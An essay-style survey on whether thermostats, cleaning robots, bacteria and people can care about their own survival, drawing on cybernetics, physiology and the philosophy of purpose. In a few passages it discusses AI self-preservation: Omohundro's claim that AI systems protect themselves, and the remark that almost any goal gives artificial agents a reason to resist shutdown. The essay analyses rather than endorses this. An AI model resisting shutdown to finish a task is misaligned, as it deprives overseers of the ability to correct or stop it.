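# Whether rule-following animals and machines care about their own continued existence

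## What it means to say that an animal or machine cares about continuing to exist

Self-preservation is behaviour that tends to keep a living thing alive. Nearly every organism shows some form of it, from single cells that swim away from poisons to people who look both ways before crossing a road. Some machines do comparable things, such as vacuum cleaners that recharge themselves. These animals and machines often behave as if they follow rules, which may come from a programmer, natural selection, or training and experience. Philosophers, physiologists and AI researchers disagree about whether a rule-following system can care about its own continued existence. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because "to care" can mean anything from acting in a certain way to dreading one's own death.

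### Four cases

A living-room thermostat set to 20 °C has a sensor wired to a switch, which turns the heating on when the room gets cold and off when it gets warm. It maintains the temperature of the air around it. This benefits the people in the room, but a cold room does the thermostat itself no harm.

A cleaning robot comes closer to looking after itself. According to Electrolux's support page *Robotic vacuum returns to the charger before it has finished cleaning*, its robot returns to the charging station when the battery falls below 20%, then resumes cleaning where it left off. The robot thus maintains its own charge and its ability to move. Some robots do more than check a threshold. In the robotics forum thread *How doe sthe automatic go to battery task work?* (RDaneelOlivav, 2022), a member explained that one software package regularly estimates how much charge the robot would use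 if it left for the charger now. But recharging is a means to the clean floor that the household wants. According to *Recharge and Resume*, from the Roomba's maker, iRobot, it lets the machine cover spaces too large for a single charge.

A bacterium that swims toward sugar is collecting fuel for its own chemistry, which stops if the fuel runs out. Receptors on its surface steer the swimming, a process called chemotaxis. The bacterium has no owner or designer, so the obvious beneficiary is the cell. The beneficiary could also be its lineage, since natural selection favoured ancestors whose swimming led to more descendants.

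The last case is a person who fears death. Two quite different processes help keep this person alive. The body holds its temperature and blood pressure steady without any thought. The person also has the idea that one day they will no longer exist, and this may lead them to see a doctor or give up smoking. In this case the person benefits in their own judgment, and could tell you so.

### Negative feedback, worked through with the thermostat

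The thermostat works by negative feedback, in which a gap between an actual value and a reference value drives a change that shrinks the gap. In *Homeostasis*, a physiologist's essay on self-regulation, Billman (2020) divides such a feedback loop into four parts: a variable to control, a sensor that measures it, a comparator that checks the measurement against the desired value (the set point), and an effector that acts on the difference. In a heated room, these are the air temperature, a thermometer, the thermostat proper and the heating.

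A real thermostat does not switch at exactly 20 °C. It has a switching band around the set point, which engineers call the hysteresis or dead band. A manual from ABB, which makes building controls, gives the example of a 21 °C set point with a band of 1.0 K (one degree Celsius): the heating comes on below 20.5 °C and goes off above 21.5 °C. The same band around 20 °C gives 19.5 and 20.5. If *T* is the room temperature and the gap is 20 − *T*, the whole rule is:

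- if the gap is more than 0.5, turn the heating on;
- if the gap is less than −0.5, turn the heating off;
- otherwise leave the heating as it is.

Suppose the room is at 20.3 °C on a winter evening with the heating off. Heat leaks out through the walls and the temperature falls below 20.0, but the heating stays off because the gap is still small. Just under 19.5, the heating comes on. The room warms past 20.0 with the heating still running, and just over 20.5 the heating goes off. The radiators are still hot, so the room may warm a little further before it cools and the cycle repeats. The temperature never settles at 20 °C, and when the thermometer reads exactly 20, the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the temperature rose or fell to get there.

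Thermostat makers set the dead band differently. PNNL's *What is the thermostat dead band?*, from a US national laboratory, puts all of it below the set point. With a setting of 70 °F and a two-degree band, the room cools to 68 °F before the heat brings it back to 70 °F. Schneider Electric's *Switching On/Off (2-Point Control)* (2024) explains that without a band, the system would switch continually. A narrow band makes the room more comfortable, but it also makes the system switch more often and wears out the drives.

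"Negative" means that the correction opposes the original change. In positive feedback, a change produces more of the same change. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of control devices, gives the example of a microphone that howls when it is too close to a loudspeaker. It also uses a toilet tank to show that causation in any feedback loop is circular. The float opens the valve, the valve lets in water, and the water lifts the float until the valve shuts, so the valve in a sense closes itself. Ktesibios of Alexandria built a water clock on this principle in the third century BC, and James Watt's governor of 1788 used it to regulate the speed of steam engines. In the 1940s the founders of cybernetics based a general account of purpose on the feedback loop.

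### Homeostasis and self-maintenance

Physiologists noticed that bodies regulate themselves long before anyone applied the mathematics of feedback to them. In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Claude Bernard argued that the tissues of higher animals live in an internal environment of blood plasma and other fluids, and that a free and independent life depends on that environment staying stable. According to *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024), Bernard thought an animal must maintain its water, heat, oxygen and energy reserves. He thought only birds and mammals had this free life, and that vital activity in plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded vertebrates rises and falls with their surroundings.

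The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926. He used the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because he meant a range, not an exact value. Cannon put normal human body temperature between 36.3 and 37.3 °C over a day. He wrote that a fall to 24 °C is not necessarily fatal, although nobody could be active at that temperature, and that a temperature that stays at 42 to 43 °C is dangerous because certain proteins in nerve cells coagulate. These limits depend on what the body can survive, whereas a thermostat's setting of 20 °C depends on what somebody finds pleasant.

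Scientists use the word "homeostasis" in more than one way. *How should we teach homeostasis?* (Kuang and Naik, 2026) points out that Cannon himself sometimes meant the stable state and sometimes the processes that sustain it. Billman treats homeostasis as unique to living things, whereas *Homeostasis as the Mechanism of Evolution* notes that people often apply the word to non-living control systems such as cruise control. If homeostasis only means that feedback holds some variable steady, a house with a thermostat has it. A narrower sense, keeping internal conditions within limits that an organism can survive, is more useful for asking whether an animal or machine cares about continuing to exist.

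Self-maintenance is a further activity, in which a system repairs, rebuilds or supplies its own parts and processes. Cannon touched on it when he remarked, in a passage Bechtel and Bich highlight, that the organism itself makes the fluid around its tissues as well as controlling it. A bacterium, for example, builds its own membrane, enzymes and sugar receptors from what it takes in.

A thermostat uses feedback to regulate the room, but it does not maintain itself. Its loop measures the temperature of the air, not the condition of the thermostat. If the sensor drifts by two degrees, the device will hold the room at the wrong temperature indefinitely. If a contact burns out, it stays burnt out until an electrician comes. Each act of regulation also wears the switch a little, and the protection against that wear comes from outside the device. ABB advises installers that a well-chosen band limits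 the number of relay operations.

The robot is an intermediate case. Unlike the thermostat's loop, its loop includes something the machine needs in order to run, its own charge. But its brushes, wheels and battery wear out, and Electrolux has a separate help article for owners on when to change the battery. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026), a theoretical paper on what adaptive systems must compute, makes a similar distinction. Many artificial systems regulate variables and run predefined responses, and can fail at both, but their continued functioning doesn't depend on their own activity in the way an organism's does.

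### Five readings of "cares"

"It cares about continuing to exist" can make at least five claims, each of which says more than the one before:

1. It acts so as to keep going (self-preserving behaviour).
2. Keeping going is its goal or function.
3. That goal is its own, and does not merely serve a designer or user.
4. Threats to it are bad for it, and move it to act.
5. It feels concern, or grasps that it could cease to exist.

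The claims are in order of strength, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, a paralysed person can dread death without being able to do anything about it. The table is a first, rough attempt to apply the claims to the four cases.

| Claim | Thermostat | Cleaning robot | Bacterium | Person who fears death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts so as to keep going | No, it acts on the room | Yes, as regards charge | Yes | Yes, as a rule |
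| Keeping going is its goal or function | No | Yes, as a means to cleaning | Usually accepted, with some dissent | Yes |
| The goal is its own | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Threats are bad for it and move it to act | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Feels concern or grasps its possible end | Very few would say so | Few would say so | Few would say so | Yes |

A person satisfies all five claims, but different parts of the person satisfy them, and not always at the same time. Someone in dreamless sleep, for example, still regulates their temperature but feels no concern about anything.

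It is unclear whether a bacterium seeks sugar in order to stay alive, though it seems natural to say so. *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory*, a medical article on the involuntary nervous system, says that systems biologists tend to regard homeostasis as an outcome more than a goal, and that nobody knows what the "purposes" of homeostatic systems are. On that view, the bacterium does act in a way that keeps it going, but the observer adds the idea that it acts for that purpose.

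People disagree more sharply about whether a goal belongs to the system itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that non-living things such as billiard balls do not care what happens to them, while natural selection has given organisms a built-in direction toward survival, growth and reproduction. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) draws a similar distinction. It holds that an AI system's objectives, like a bed's function, come from its makers and users, whereas an oak's growth is an end that arises from what an oak is.

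Some people think the difference between animals and machines is only one of degree. In a discussion on the blog Conscious Entities, one commenter argued that a Roomba's drive to reach its charger when power runs low is exactly analogous to human hunger. Another replied that one might as well say a falling rock wants to reach the bottom of the hill. This commenter described a thermostat as a simple control circuit and a Roomba as a clever arrangement of such circuits, and said that either "wants" something only in a metaphorical sense. The first commenter accepted the comparison with the rock. He answered that all these things tend toward some state but differ in what specified it, which was physics alone for the rock, natural selection as well for a bacterium, and a human being for the thermostat. Both sides agree on how the Roomba works, but they disagree about whether hunger is anything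 more than the same kind of process.

The philosopher Margaret Boden held in *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018* that computers cannot care because they have no needs, and that without needs they have no real goals either (Boden, 2018). In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018), she accuses the AI researcher Steve Omohundro of begging the question when he writes of AI systems that are "highly motivated" and protect themselves, because he assumes that they can have goals in the same caring sense as people. Her objection is weaker if Omohundro needs to claim only that a machine will act to stay running, since it can do that without caring in Boden's sense. Conscious Entities makes the related point in reply to her that a system might do dangerous things without having human motives.

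Felt concern raises the question of consciousness, on which experts disagree most. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as decisive, from outward behaviour through computation to the organism and its environment, and combine them in a probability model. The model passes sanity checks on a human and a thermostat. For current language models, it gives a probability of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories the user favours and how they read the evidence. Chandaria and colleagues say this spread shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and is not a measurement. Consciousness also isn't quite the same as the last claim on the list, because a system might represent the fact that someone could switch it off, and reason about it correctly, while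 feeling nothing.

### Written, inherited and learned rules

People who doubt that a machine cares often say that it "only follows its programming". The phrase runs together rules with quite different origins.

A fixed rule links a situation to a response, and either someone wrote it or the system inherited it. A thermostat's rule is written. In ESPHome's *Thermostat Climate Controller*, the documentation for a piece of home-automation software, the user types "20 °C" into a configuration file, and the permitted deviations default to 0.5 °C. Inherited rules have no author, as in the example *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives of an animal that spits out a poisonous berry. The response stops the animal from swallowing the berry, a behavior that selection would otherwise have eliminated by killing the animals that did it.

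A learned rule is one that training or experience set or changed. Billman gives the example of a cat, which soon learns to tell a mouse from the neighbour's dog and adjusts its behaviour and physiology accordingly. A language model's rules are mostly learned in this sense, because its behaviour comes largely from training, although an operator can add written instructions.

A system with fixed rules can anticipate changes in a limited way without learning. For example, a heating system with a sensor on the window can start the furnace as soon as the window opens, before the room has cooled. Billman calls this feedforward control, and a programmer can write it in a line or two.

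The origin of a rule does not settle whose goal it serves. One commenter on Conscious Entities called natural selection "programming by nature", which would put the bacterium in the same position as the robot. But the same commenter noted that sex is enjoyable because it led to reproduction, yet people who use contraception pursue the enjoyment while preventing the reproduction. Individuals do not necessarily pursue what natural selection favoured, and the same might be true of survival.

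### From Descartes to the present questions

The oldest form of this dispute is about animals. René Descartes maintained in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that one can explain what animals do without giving them a soul. According to *The use of scripture in the beast machine controversy*, this set off a debate in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Hatfield, in *Animals*, explains that Descartes denied animals feeling because he thought only an immaterial mind could feel. *A Brute to the Brutes* (1978) objects that "it is an automaton" does not imply "it cannot feel", and adds that in Descartes' own scheme the same mechanical physiology operates in human beings.

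That dispute leaves two questions, which need different kinds of evidence. One is which of the five claims are true of which systems. Physiology, animal experiments and tests of machines can do a lot to answer it for claims about how a system behaves and what moves it to act, but rather less for claims about what it feels.

The other question is whether deflationary accounts leave out something real about how organisms regulate themselves. These accounts explain "care" or "purpose" as feedback, programming or a useful way of speaking, with nothing further behind the word. Bechtel and Bich believe that when physiologists took the thermostat as their model, they lost sight of the question Bernard and Cannon had been asking, which was how an organism keeps itself able to carry on the activities that keep it alive. A deflationist can accept this history and reply that a fuller description of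 those activities will still describe mechanisms.

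## Arguments for describing animals and machines in the same terms

The case for describing animals and machines in the same terms began with a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* proposed that scientists could study a cat and a torpedo by the same method if they ignored what each was made of and recorded only its inputs and outputs. Rosenblueth was a physiologist who had worked with Cannon at Harvard, while Wiener, a mathematician, and Bigelow, an engineer, had been developing feedback systems to aim anti-aircraft guns.

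### From behaviour to purpose

They count as "behaviour" any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that someone could detect from outside. This covers almost everything, so they narrow it in four steps:

1. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and otherwise passive. A thrown stone is passive. So is a soaring bird, which steers by energy that stays outside it.
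2. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event.
3. Purposeful behaviour is feedback-controlled if signals from the goal correct it on the way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but probably too fast for any such correction.
4. Feedback-controlled behaviour is predictive if it aims ahead. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, whereas a cat runs toward the place where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee two paths.

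"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" keeps the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior controlled by feedback. Scientists distrusted teleology, or explanation by ends, because it seemed to put the cause after the effect. In a feedback system, the error comes before the correction, so the system can be both teleological and fully deterministic.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that the phrase "may interpret" in the second step is vague, but defends it with the example of someone who decides to drink a glass of water. This person selects a purpose without choosing which muscles to move. The paper regards that as a physiological fact that doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation.

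"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts a machine as purposeful only if its behavior is directed at a final condition. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement has no final condition to reach. The paper calls a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because homing in is part of how it works. This is a weaker claim than saying that the goal is the torpedo's own, since the navy wanted the ship sunk. The torpedo is also an odd model for anything that cares about continuing to exist, because it succeeds by destroying itself. If the argument works, it shows that a machine can have a goal, but that goal need not be survival.

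The best evidence for the shared vocabulary was medical. A machine steering toward a moving light can overshoot, get a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, do something very similar. They look normal at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings further the closer it gets to the mouth. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), a history of such comparisons, reports that Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether a disorder like this existed, and Rosenblueth immediately named it. Based on the similarity, they proposed that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement, which neurologists could then investigate.

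They wrote that functional study, their term for the study of internal organisation, "reveals deep differences" between animals and machines. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids, and machines largely of metal. The fastest nerve fibres carry about a thousand impulses a second, while electronic devices of the time could carry a million or more. The eye compensates for its slowness by having about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods, whereas a television receiver works like a single cone scanning very fast. These differences all concern materials, energy or signals. Strangely, the list omits a cat's need to eat and heal, which a torpedo does not share.

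Nahas distinguishes two kinds of analogy to explain how much the comparison can support. One kind uses known similarities between two things as evidence that they probably share others. The other compares relations, as in "gloves are to hands as socks are to feet". The 1943 argument is of the second kind, with the torpedo related to the ship as the cat is to the mouse. This supports conclusions about steering and overshooting, but gives no reason to think that the torpedo feels hunger as a cat does.

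### Taylor's objections and the reply

The definitions cover some unlikely things. Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), noted that by them a perfectly still object "behaves" as long as the things around it move. Nahas reports two more of Taylor's examples. A roulette wheel would count as purposeful if someone added a weight to it, because it would then tend to stop in one place. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January would have stopping as its goal, because it has reached a definite relation in time to another event.

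The method in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) also excludes some goals. King Arthur's knights searched for the Holy Grail, which does not exist and so cannot send signals to correct the search. Even a torpedo's goal is the destruction of the ship, which has not happened yet, rather than the ship itself. If a goal can be imaginary or in the future, the natural place to look for it is inside the system, for instance in a knight's idea of the Grail, but the 1943 method rules out looking there.

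Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their main example, a car that follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. They insisted that observers must be able to recognise purpose from the act, without studying or speculating about the thing that acts. They accepted some of the odd consequences and revised their scheme to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as that of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. The revised scheme is consistent, but because it counts compass needles as purposeful, we learn little about cats by calling them purposeful.

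The example works from the man's point of view, since he should jump out of the way whether a driver or instruments control the car. But a driver might brake on seeing that this is the wrong man, while the instruments would carry on unless somebody had provided for that. Rosenblueth and Wiener could answer that this is a further difference in behaviour, which a patient observer would eventually notice. Yet even if the two cars had moved identically, the police would arrest the driver of one and look for whoever set the controls of the other. They would want to know whose purpose the car was serving, which a record of its movements does not show.

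Taylor then published a rejoinder with his own definition. He proposed that behaviour is purposeful if the agent desires some future state of affairs and believes that the behaviour will help bring it about. He used "desires" and "believes" broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

Taylor added that the cybernetic thesis was hardly new. Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed much the same idea, including the example of the thermostat, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* in 1917. Perry provisionally defined an agent as acting with purpose when agreement with its expectation determines the action. Nahas explains that Perry thought the terms "means" and "ends" properly apply only where there is learning. An animal that learns by trial and error has a standing drive, which determines what counts as success,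 and it keeps the actions that satisfy the drive. Those actions are means because the animal selected them for their results. A thermostat makes no such selection, but a program that learns by trial and error does, so Perry's test separates simple devices from complicated ones more than it separates machines from animals.

### Thermostats with beliefs, and the intentional stance

If a person can believe in a chair without thinking about it, perhaps a thermostat can believe something about the room. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, accepted that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when this conveys the same information as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.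 People can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, but McCarthy chose it because the principle is easiest to see in a simple case. He expected the practice to be most useful for systems whose structure people only partly know.

The philosopher John Searle objected in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats has lost the distinction it was supposed to explain, between things with minds and things without. The three beliefs McCarthy attributes to a thermostat are all about the room. None is about the thermostat itself, so even on his account it has no belief about whether it should continue to exist.

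Daniel Dennett developed the idea into a general theory, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as designed, as people do with alarm clocks they have never opened. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Chess players do this when they expect a computer to see a threat to its queen and move the queen. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really is a believer, and there is no deeper fact about whether it has beliefs.

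Describing things by what they want would be uninformative if it worked on everything. Dennett's test case is a lectern, which one could describe as wanting above all to stay where it is. That description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone knew that already. Saying that a cleaning robot "wants to recharge" is somewhat informative, because it predicts that the robot will head for its dock from different rooms and go around a chair that wasn't there yesterday.

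Dennett also argued against an overly deflationary view. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern, because the broker could have placed the same order in countless physically different ways, by telephone or in writing, with the same effect on the market. One can see this pattern only by treating the broker as someone who wants to buy shares. The same applies to an animal that escapes a predator by running, hiding or playing dead.

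Wants of this kind explain how a threat can make a system act without explaining how the threat could be bad for it. The robot's behavior would be just as predictable if its battery running out did it no harm.

### Organisms that run a programme

Evolutionary biologists had their own reasons to want a respectable way to talk about purpose. Ernst Mayr (1974), in *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis*, reported that many biologists thought statements about purpose lose something important without their teleology. Nahas gives the example of a turtle: "The turtle went ashore to lay her eggs" gives a biologist reason to ask what produces this behaviour, while "The turtle went ashore and laid her eggs" only puts two events in order.

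Mayr called a process "teleonomic" if a programme directs it toward a goal. The programme is something material that exists before the process starts, so no future event has to cause anything. He put a falling stone in a separate class because only natural laws determine where it ends up. He thought that Rosenblueth and his colleagues had overrated feedback, which corrects errors but does not set the goal. A person sets the thermostat, and a naval officer picks the torpedo's target. In an organism, he argued, the genetic programme sets the goal. Natural selection shaped that programme but has no goals itself, because it only preserves what has already succeeded.

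He did not think genes explain every purpose. In an interview on Web of Stories, he gave the example of lions splitting into two groups to surround their prey, which he put in a separate category of action based on planning.

Nahas gives two reasons to doubt that the genetic programme does for the turtle what the officer does for the torpedo. First, following the historian Evelyn Fox Keller, he points out that biologists described genes both as the controllers and as the things being controlled, so it was never clear what was running the programme. Second, programmes in the ordinary sense have programmers who want something. Without a programmer, there is a causal sequence with a typical ending, but it is hard to say why that ending is a goal. Still, Mayr's account treats the turtle and the computer alike, which is a problem for a popular argument about machines.

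### "It only follows its programming"

In full, the argument goes something like this:

1. Everything the machine does follows from rules that something else gave it.
2. If everything a system does follows from rules that something else gave it, the system has no goals or concerns of its own.
3. A system with no goals or concerns of its own does not care whether it continues to exist.
4. So the machine does not care whether it continues to exist.

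The third step is close to a definition, so the argument depends mainly on the second, which as it stands applies too widely. A newborn turtle heads for the sea by a rule it inherited. People do not choose their genes, or the parents and teachers who trained them, so if the first step is true of machines, it is arguably true of people as well. Yet people do care whether they live. Anyone defending the conclusion for machines must therefore show how a machine's rules are different. Three obvious candidates are where the rules came from, how rigid they are, and how well we understand them.

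The fact that a designer wrote a machine's rules, while an animal's evolved, may not settle whether the machine can care about its survival. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether it was born or made in a laboratory. If a laboratory assembled a cat molecule by molecule, the cat would get hungry and run away from dogs, and it is hard to believe that its fear would be less real because of how it was made. Philosophers who define biological functions by their history might deny that its heart has the function of pumping blood. Origin could therefore matter to whether survival is the cat's function, but it seems much less relevant to whether a dog frightens the cat.

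Living things and machines can't be neatly separated by their origins. *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (Bongard and Levin, 2021) points out that engineers now breed some machines. An evolutionary algorithm generates random designs, scores them, and replaces the worst with altered copies of the survivors. People have used such algorithms to produce robots, parts of jet engines and even synthetic organisms. In most of these cases a person still chooses how the designs are scored, so the machine still serves people's goals. But that objection concerns whose goals the machine serves rather than how its rules arose.

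The word "only" suggests a rigid machine that does the same thing whatever happens. That describes a thermostat but not a system that learns. Bongard and Levin note that, for many recent machines, engineers can specify the algorithm that builds or trains the system far more easily than what the resulting system will do. Rigidity is also a poor guide to whether people care, since someone who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away by a fixed reflex and still minds the burn. Flexibility is evidence of a goal, for the reason Perry gives: when a system's first attempt fails and it tries another, this suggests that both attempts serve the same end. But it is weak evidence that failure would be bad for the system, since a route-planning program also tries another road.

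In a mailing-list exchange with John Sowa, a correspondent named Ricardo suggested that people say a thing "wants" something when they don't understand where its behaviour comes from. We understand where programmed behaviour comes from, so we may stop describing it as wanting. On this view, the difference between animals and machines lies in how much the observer knows about them.

Ricardo may be right about how people often talk, but the suggestion does not explain what wanting is. Something can be mysterious without wanting anything. Earthquakes were mysterious for most of history, and seismologists who cannot predict them do not say that earthquakes want to happen. Understanding what causes a want also does not remove it, since a physiologist who knows exactly which hormones cause hunger still wants to eat when hungry.

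Sowa replied that living things pass tests that nothing else passes except human inventions. A bacterium swims up a glucose gradient. A ship can also go upstream, but only because people designed it to. This gives Ricardo an objective difference rather than one in our knowledge, but the argument relies heavily on the exception for human inventions. Since ships and bacteria both pass the test, Sowa has to separate them by their origin.

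None of the three candidates justifies the second step. People who say "it only follows its programming" probably mean that the rules serve somebody other than the machine. The philosopher Hans Jonas accused cybernetics of missing this when he distinguished serving a purpose from carrying one out. That is a better argument, but it is about needs and interests, not programming. The failure of the original argument does not show that any machine cares about its own continued existence. A thermostat probably does not, though not because it follows a rule.

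### One scale of goals and care

Deflationists describe animals and machines in the same terms by explaining away what seemed special about animals, while other writers extend to machines the terms used for animals. Bongard and Levin, a roboticist and a biologist, say that living things "actively care about what happens" and that experience can reward or punish them, and they mean this as more than a manner of speaking. But they also reject a sharp line between life and machine. They propose a continuum of agency on which a system's place does not depend on what it is made of or how it came about.

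Bongard and Levin's main example of goals below the level of the whole animal is the tadpole. While a tadpole swims and competes with its neighbours, the parts of its face move into the arrangement of a frog's face, and they can get there even from an abnormal starting position. Meanwhile, its tissues compete for nutrients, and individual cells keep their own chemistry in balance. Each level reaches its end despite disturbances. Bongard and Levin describe these ends as goals in the cybernetic sense, which dates from 1943.

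In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Thomas Doctor, Michael Levin and colleagues compare systems by how far their care extends in space and time. By care they mean, roughly, concern to relieve stress, where stress is the gap between how things are and how they should be for the system. A bacterium's care extends to nearby sugar over the next few minutes, a dog's covers a larger territory and a longer period, and a person's can include strangers and events after the person's own death. The scale can also include artificial systems.

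This proposal usefully separates how much a system cares about from what it consists of. It also makes survival only one possible object of care, which fits the fact that people give up their lives for their children. Its weak point is the definition of stress. Any negative feedback loop works to close such a gap, including a thermostat's. If that is enough for care, the scale begins at the thermostat and "care" is just a new name for negative feedback, which a deflationist could accept. If it isn't enough, the theory has to explain what makes the gap matter to the system, and the size of the region the system cares about doesn't explain this.

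Nahas thinks that counting similarities cannot settle whether organisms "really are" machines, because the meaning of "machine" changes with every new kind of machine. His criticism applies to Bongard and Levin too. They agree that the meaning has changed and take it as a reason to update the definition. They judge a metaphor by whether it leads to good experiments.

### What would count against each view

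A strict deflationist expects that, once we know the mechanism and the surroundings, adding "it cares" will never improve a prediction. This is already doubtful in practice for animals, because nobody predicts a fleeing deer's movements from its neurons. A milder deflationist grants that such words are useful and denies only that they refer to anything beyond mechanisms and our interest in them. A standard of success or failure that does not depend on anyone's interest would count against this view. Cannon's limits for body temperature look like such a standard, since nobody can reset them as they would a thermostat. If they are, some of what "care" refers to is in the organism. The deflationist could still call it a mechanism, but could no longer say that the goal is only in our description.

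On Dennett's view, a system that wishes to survive will act on that wish even in situations that are new to it. An animal with this wish that avoids one danger by habit should also find some way to avoid an unfamiliar one. If it stops avoiding danger when the familiar cue is missing, a list of rules describes its behaviour better than a wish to survive does. Artificial agents are harder to judge because almost any goal gives them a reason to avoid shutdown, so an agent that resists may want only to finish its task.

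If animals and machines lie on a continuum, methods that work on animals should also work, to varying degrees, on cells, tissues and machines. Researchers should be able to change what a tissue builds by changing its goal, without rearranging its parts one by one. Repeated failures of such methods would count against the continuum, and so would the discovery that caring depends on a feature that all organisms have and no machine has even slightly. Bongard and Levin concede that current machines lack something of this sort, because their parts do not pursue goals of their own at every level as an organism's do. They call the gap temporary, and if they said that of every gap, no finding could count against their view. But they also made a forecast that could turn out wrong. They expected engineers to build machines before long whose parts trade, cooperate and compete as cells do, and in which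 some parts would stop cooperating with the whole, as cancer cells do in a body.

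## Arguments that only living things have needs

The philosopher Hans Jonas published a critique of cybernetics in 1953 and reprinted it in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, explains that Jonas doubted that the feedback loops that steer a missile also explain why an animal acts, though he did not dispute the engineering. Jonas argued that an animal acts because it needs something, and that cybernetics had no concept of need.

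### Death as a final condition

The 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined a goal as a final condition that behaviour reaches. Jonas replied that every organism reaches a final condition when it dies, so on this definition death is the goal of life. He thought an organism's real goal is the process of living. As Hverven and Netland explain in *Projection or encounter* (2021), the organism has to keep this process going and never completes it.

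This refutes the bare definition, but a cybernetician can repair it. A torpedo that drifts off course steers back toward the ship, but an animal's corrections, such as recovering from an illness, mostly lead away from death. So the cybernetician can define a goal as whatever condition a system's corrections restore, and drop the word "final", since a thermostat may hold a temperature for years. The new definition fits body temperature and the thermostat equally well, so Jonas needs a further argument to exclude the thermostat.

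### The torpedo with a pilot

Jonas next imagines a torpedo with a person inside who steers it toward a ship. Based on Sachs's account, the argument goes like this:

1. The purpose of hitting the ship belongs to the pilot, and the torpedo is the pilot's instrument.
2. A device now replaces the pilot and turns signals from the ship into movements of the rudder.
3. The device has no purpose. It is one more mechanical part, and can no more stop itself from running down than the other parts can.
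4. The torpedo as a whole had no purpose of its own while the pilot was on board, and it does not acquire one because the pilot has left.
5. So the purpose lies with whoever uses the torpedo.

The third step assumes what Jonas has to prove. Rosenblueth and his colleagues would say that the device does exactly what made the pilot's steering purposeful. Jonas disagrees because the device, unlike the pilot, who eats and heals, cannot keep itself from running down. But it isn't obvious why something must be able to keep itself alive to aim at a ship. Jonas has to rely on his theory of need to explain this, so the pilot case illustrates the theory without independently supporting it.

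The fourth step is also doubtful, because a whole can have properties that none of its parts has. For example, no single cell in the pilot's brain wants to sink a ship. The philosopher John Haugeland made the same point in an interview (Pagondiotis and Haugeland, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, 2006) about John Searle's argument that a man could follow rules for answering Chinese messages without understanding Chinese. Haugeland said the hope was that the whole system would understand Chinese, and nobody had suggested that the part that follows the rules would.

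The comparison between the pilot and the device is more persuasive about survival than about purpose. The explosion would kill the pilot and destroy the device, but only the pilot has a reason to bail out. An engineer could make the device abort the attack, but would presumably do so to save the navy the cost of a torpedo.

Jonas thought that cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose, as a hammer does, with having one, as a carpenter does. The distinction is sound, but a thing can do both. A sheepdog serves the farmer and also wants its dinner, so a machine's usefulness to its owner doesn't show that it has no purposes of its own. In a review of *The Phenomenon of Life*, Di Paolo identifies the extra condition that Jonas had in mind when he writes that a goal-seeking machine's purposes "do not feed back into its constitution". Some of the food a sheepdog eats becomes part of its body,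 but finding a ship does nothing to build or maintain a torpedo.

### The scientist's own purposes

Jonas also complained that cyberneticians explain other people's purposes as feedback but take for granted that they themselves do research to find the truth. Hverven and Netland describe a more general form of this argument, which they call a performative self-contradiction. People who argue that purposes do not exist are trying to convince somebody, and that is a purpose. They can answer that the experience of purpose is an illusion, but then they must accept that they aren't really trying to communicate anything.

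The charge of inconsistency is a serious problem for anyone who denies that purposes exist, but Wiener and his colleagues did not deny that. They could describe their own research as feedback-controlled behaviour, corrected by failed experiments and critical colleagues, without exempting themselves from their theory. Jonas could object that this description omits what it is like to want the truth, but that is a different objection from inconsistency.

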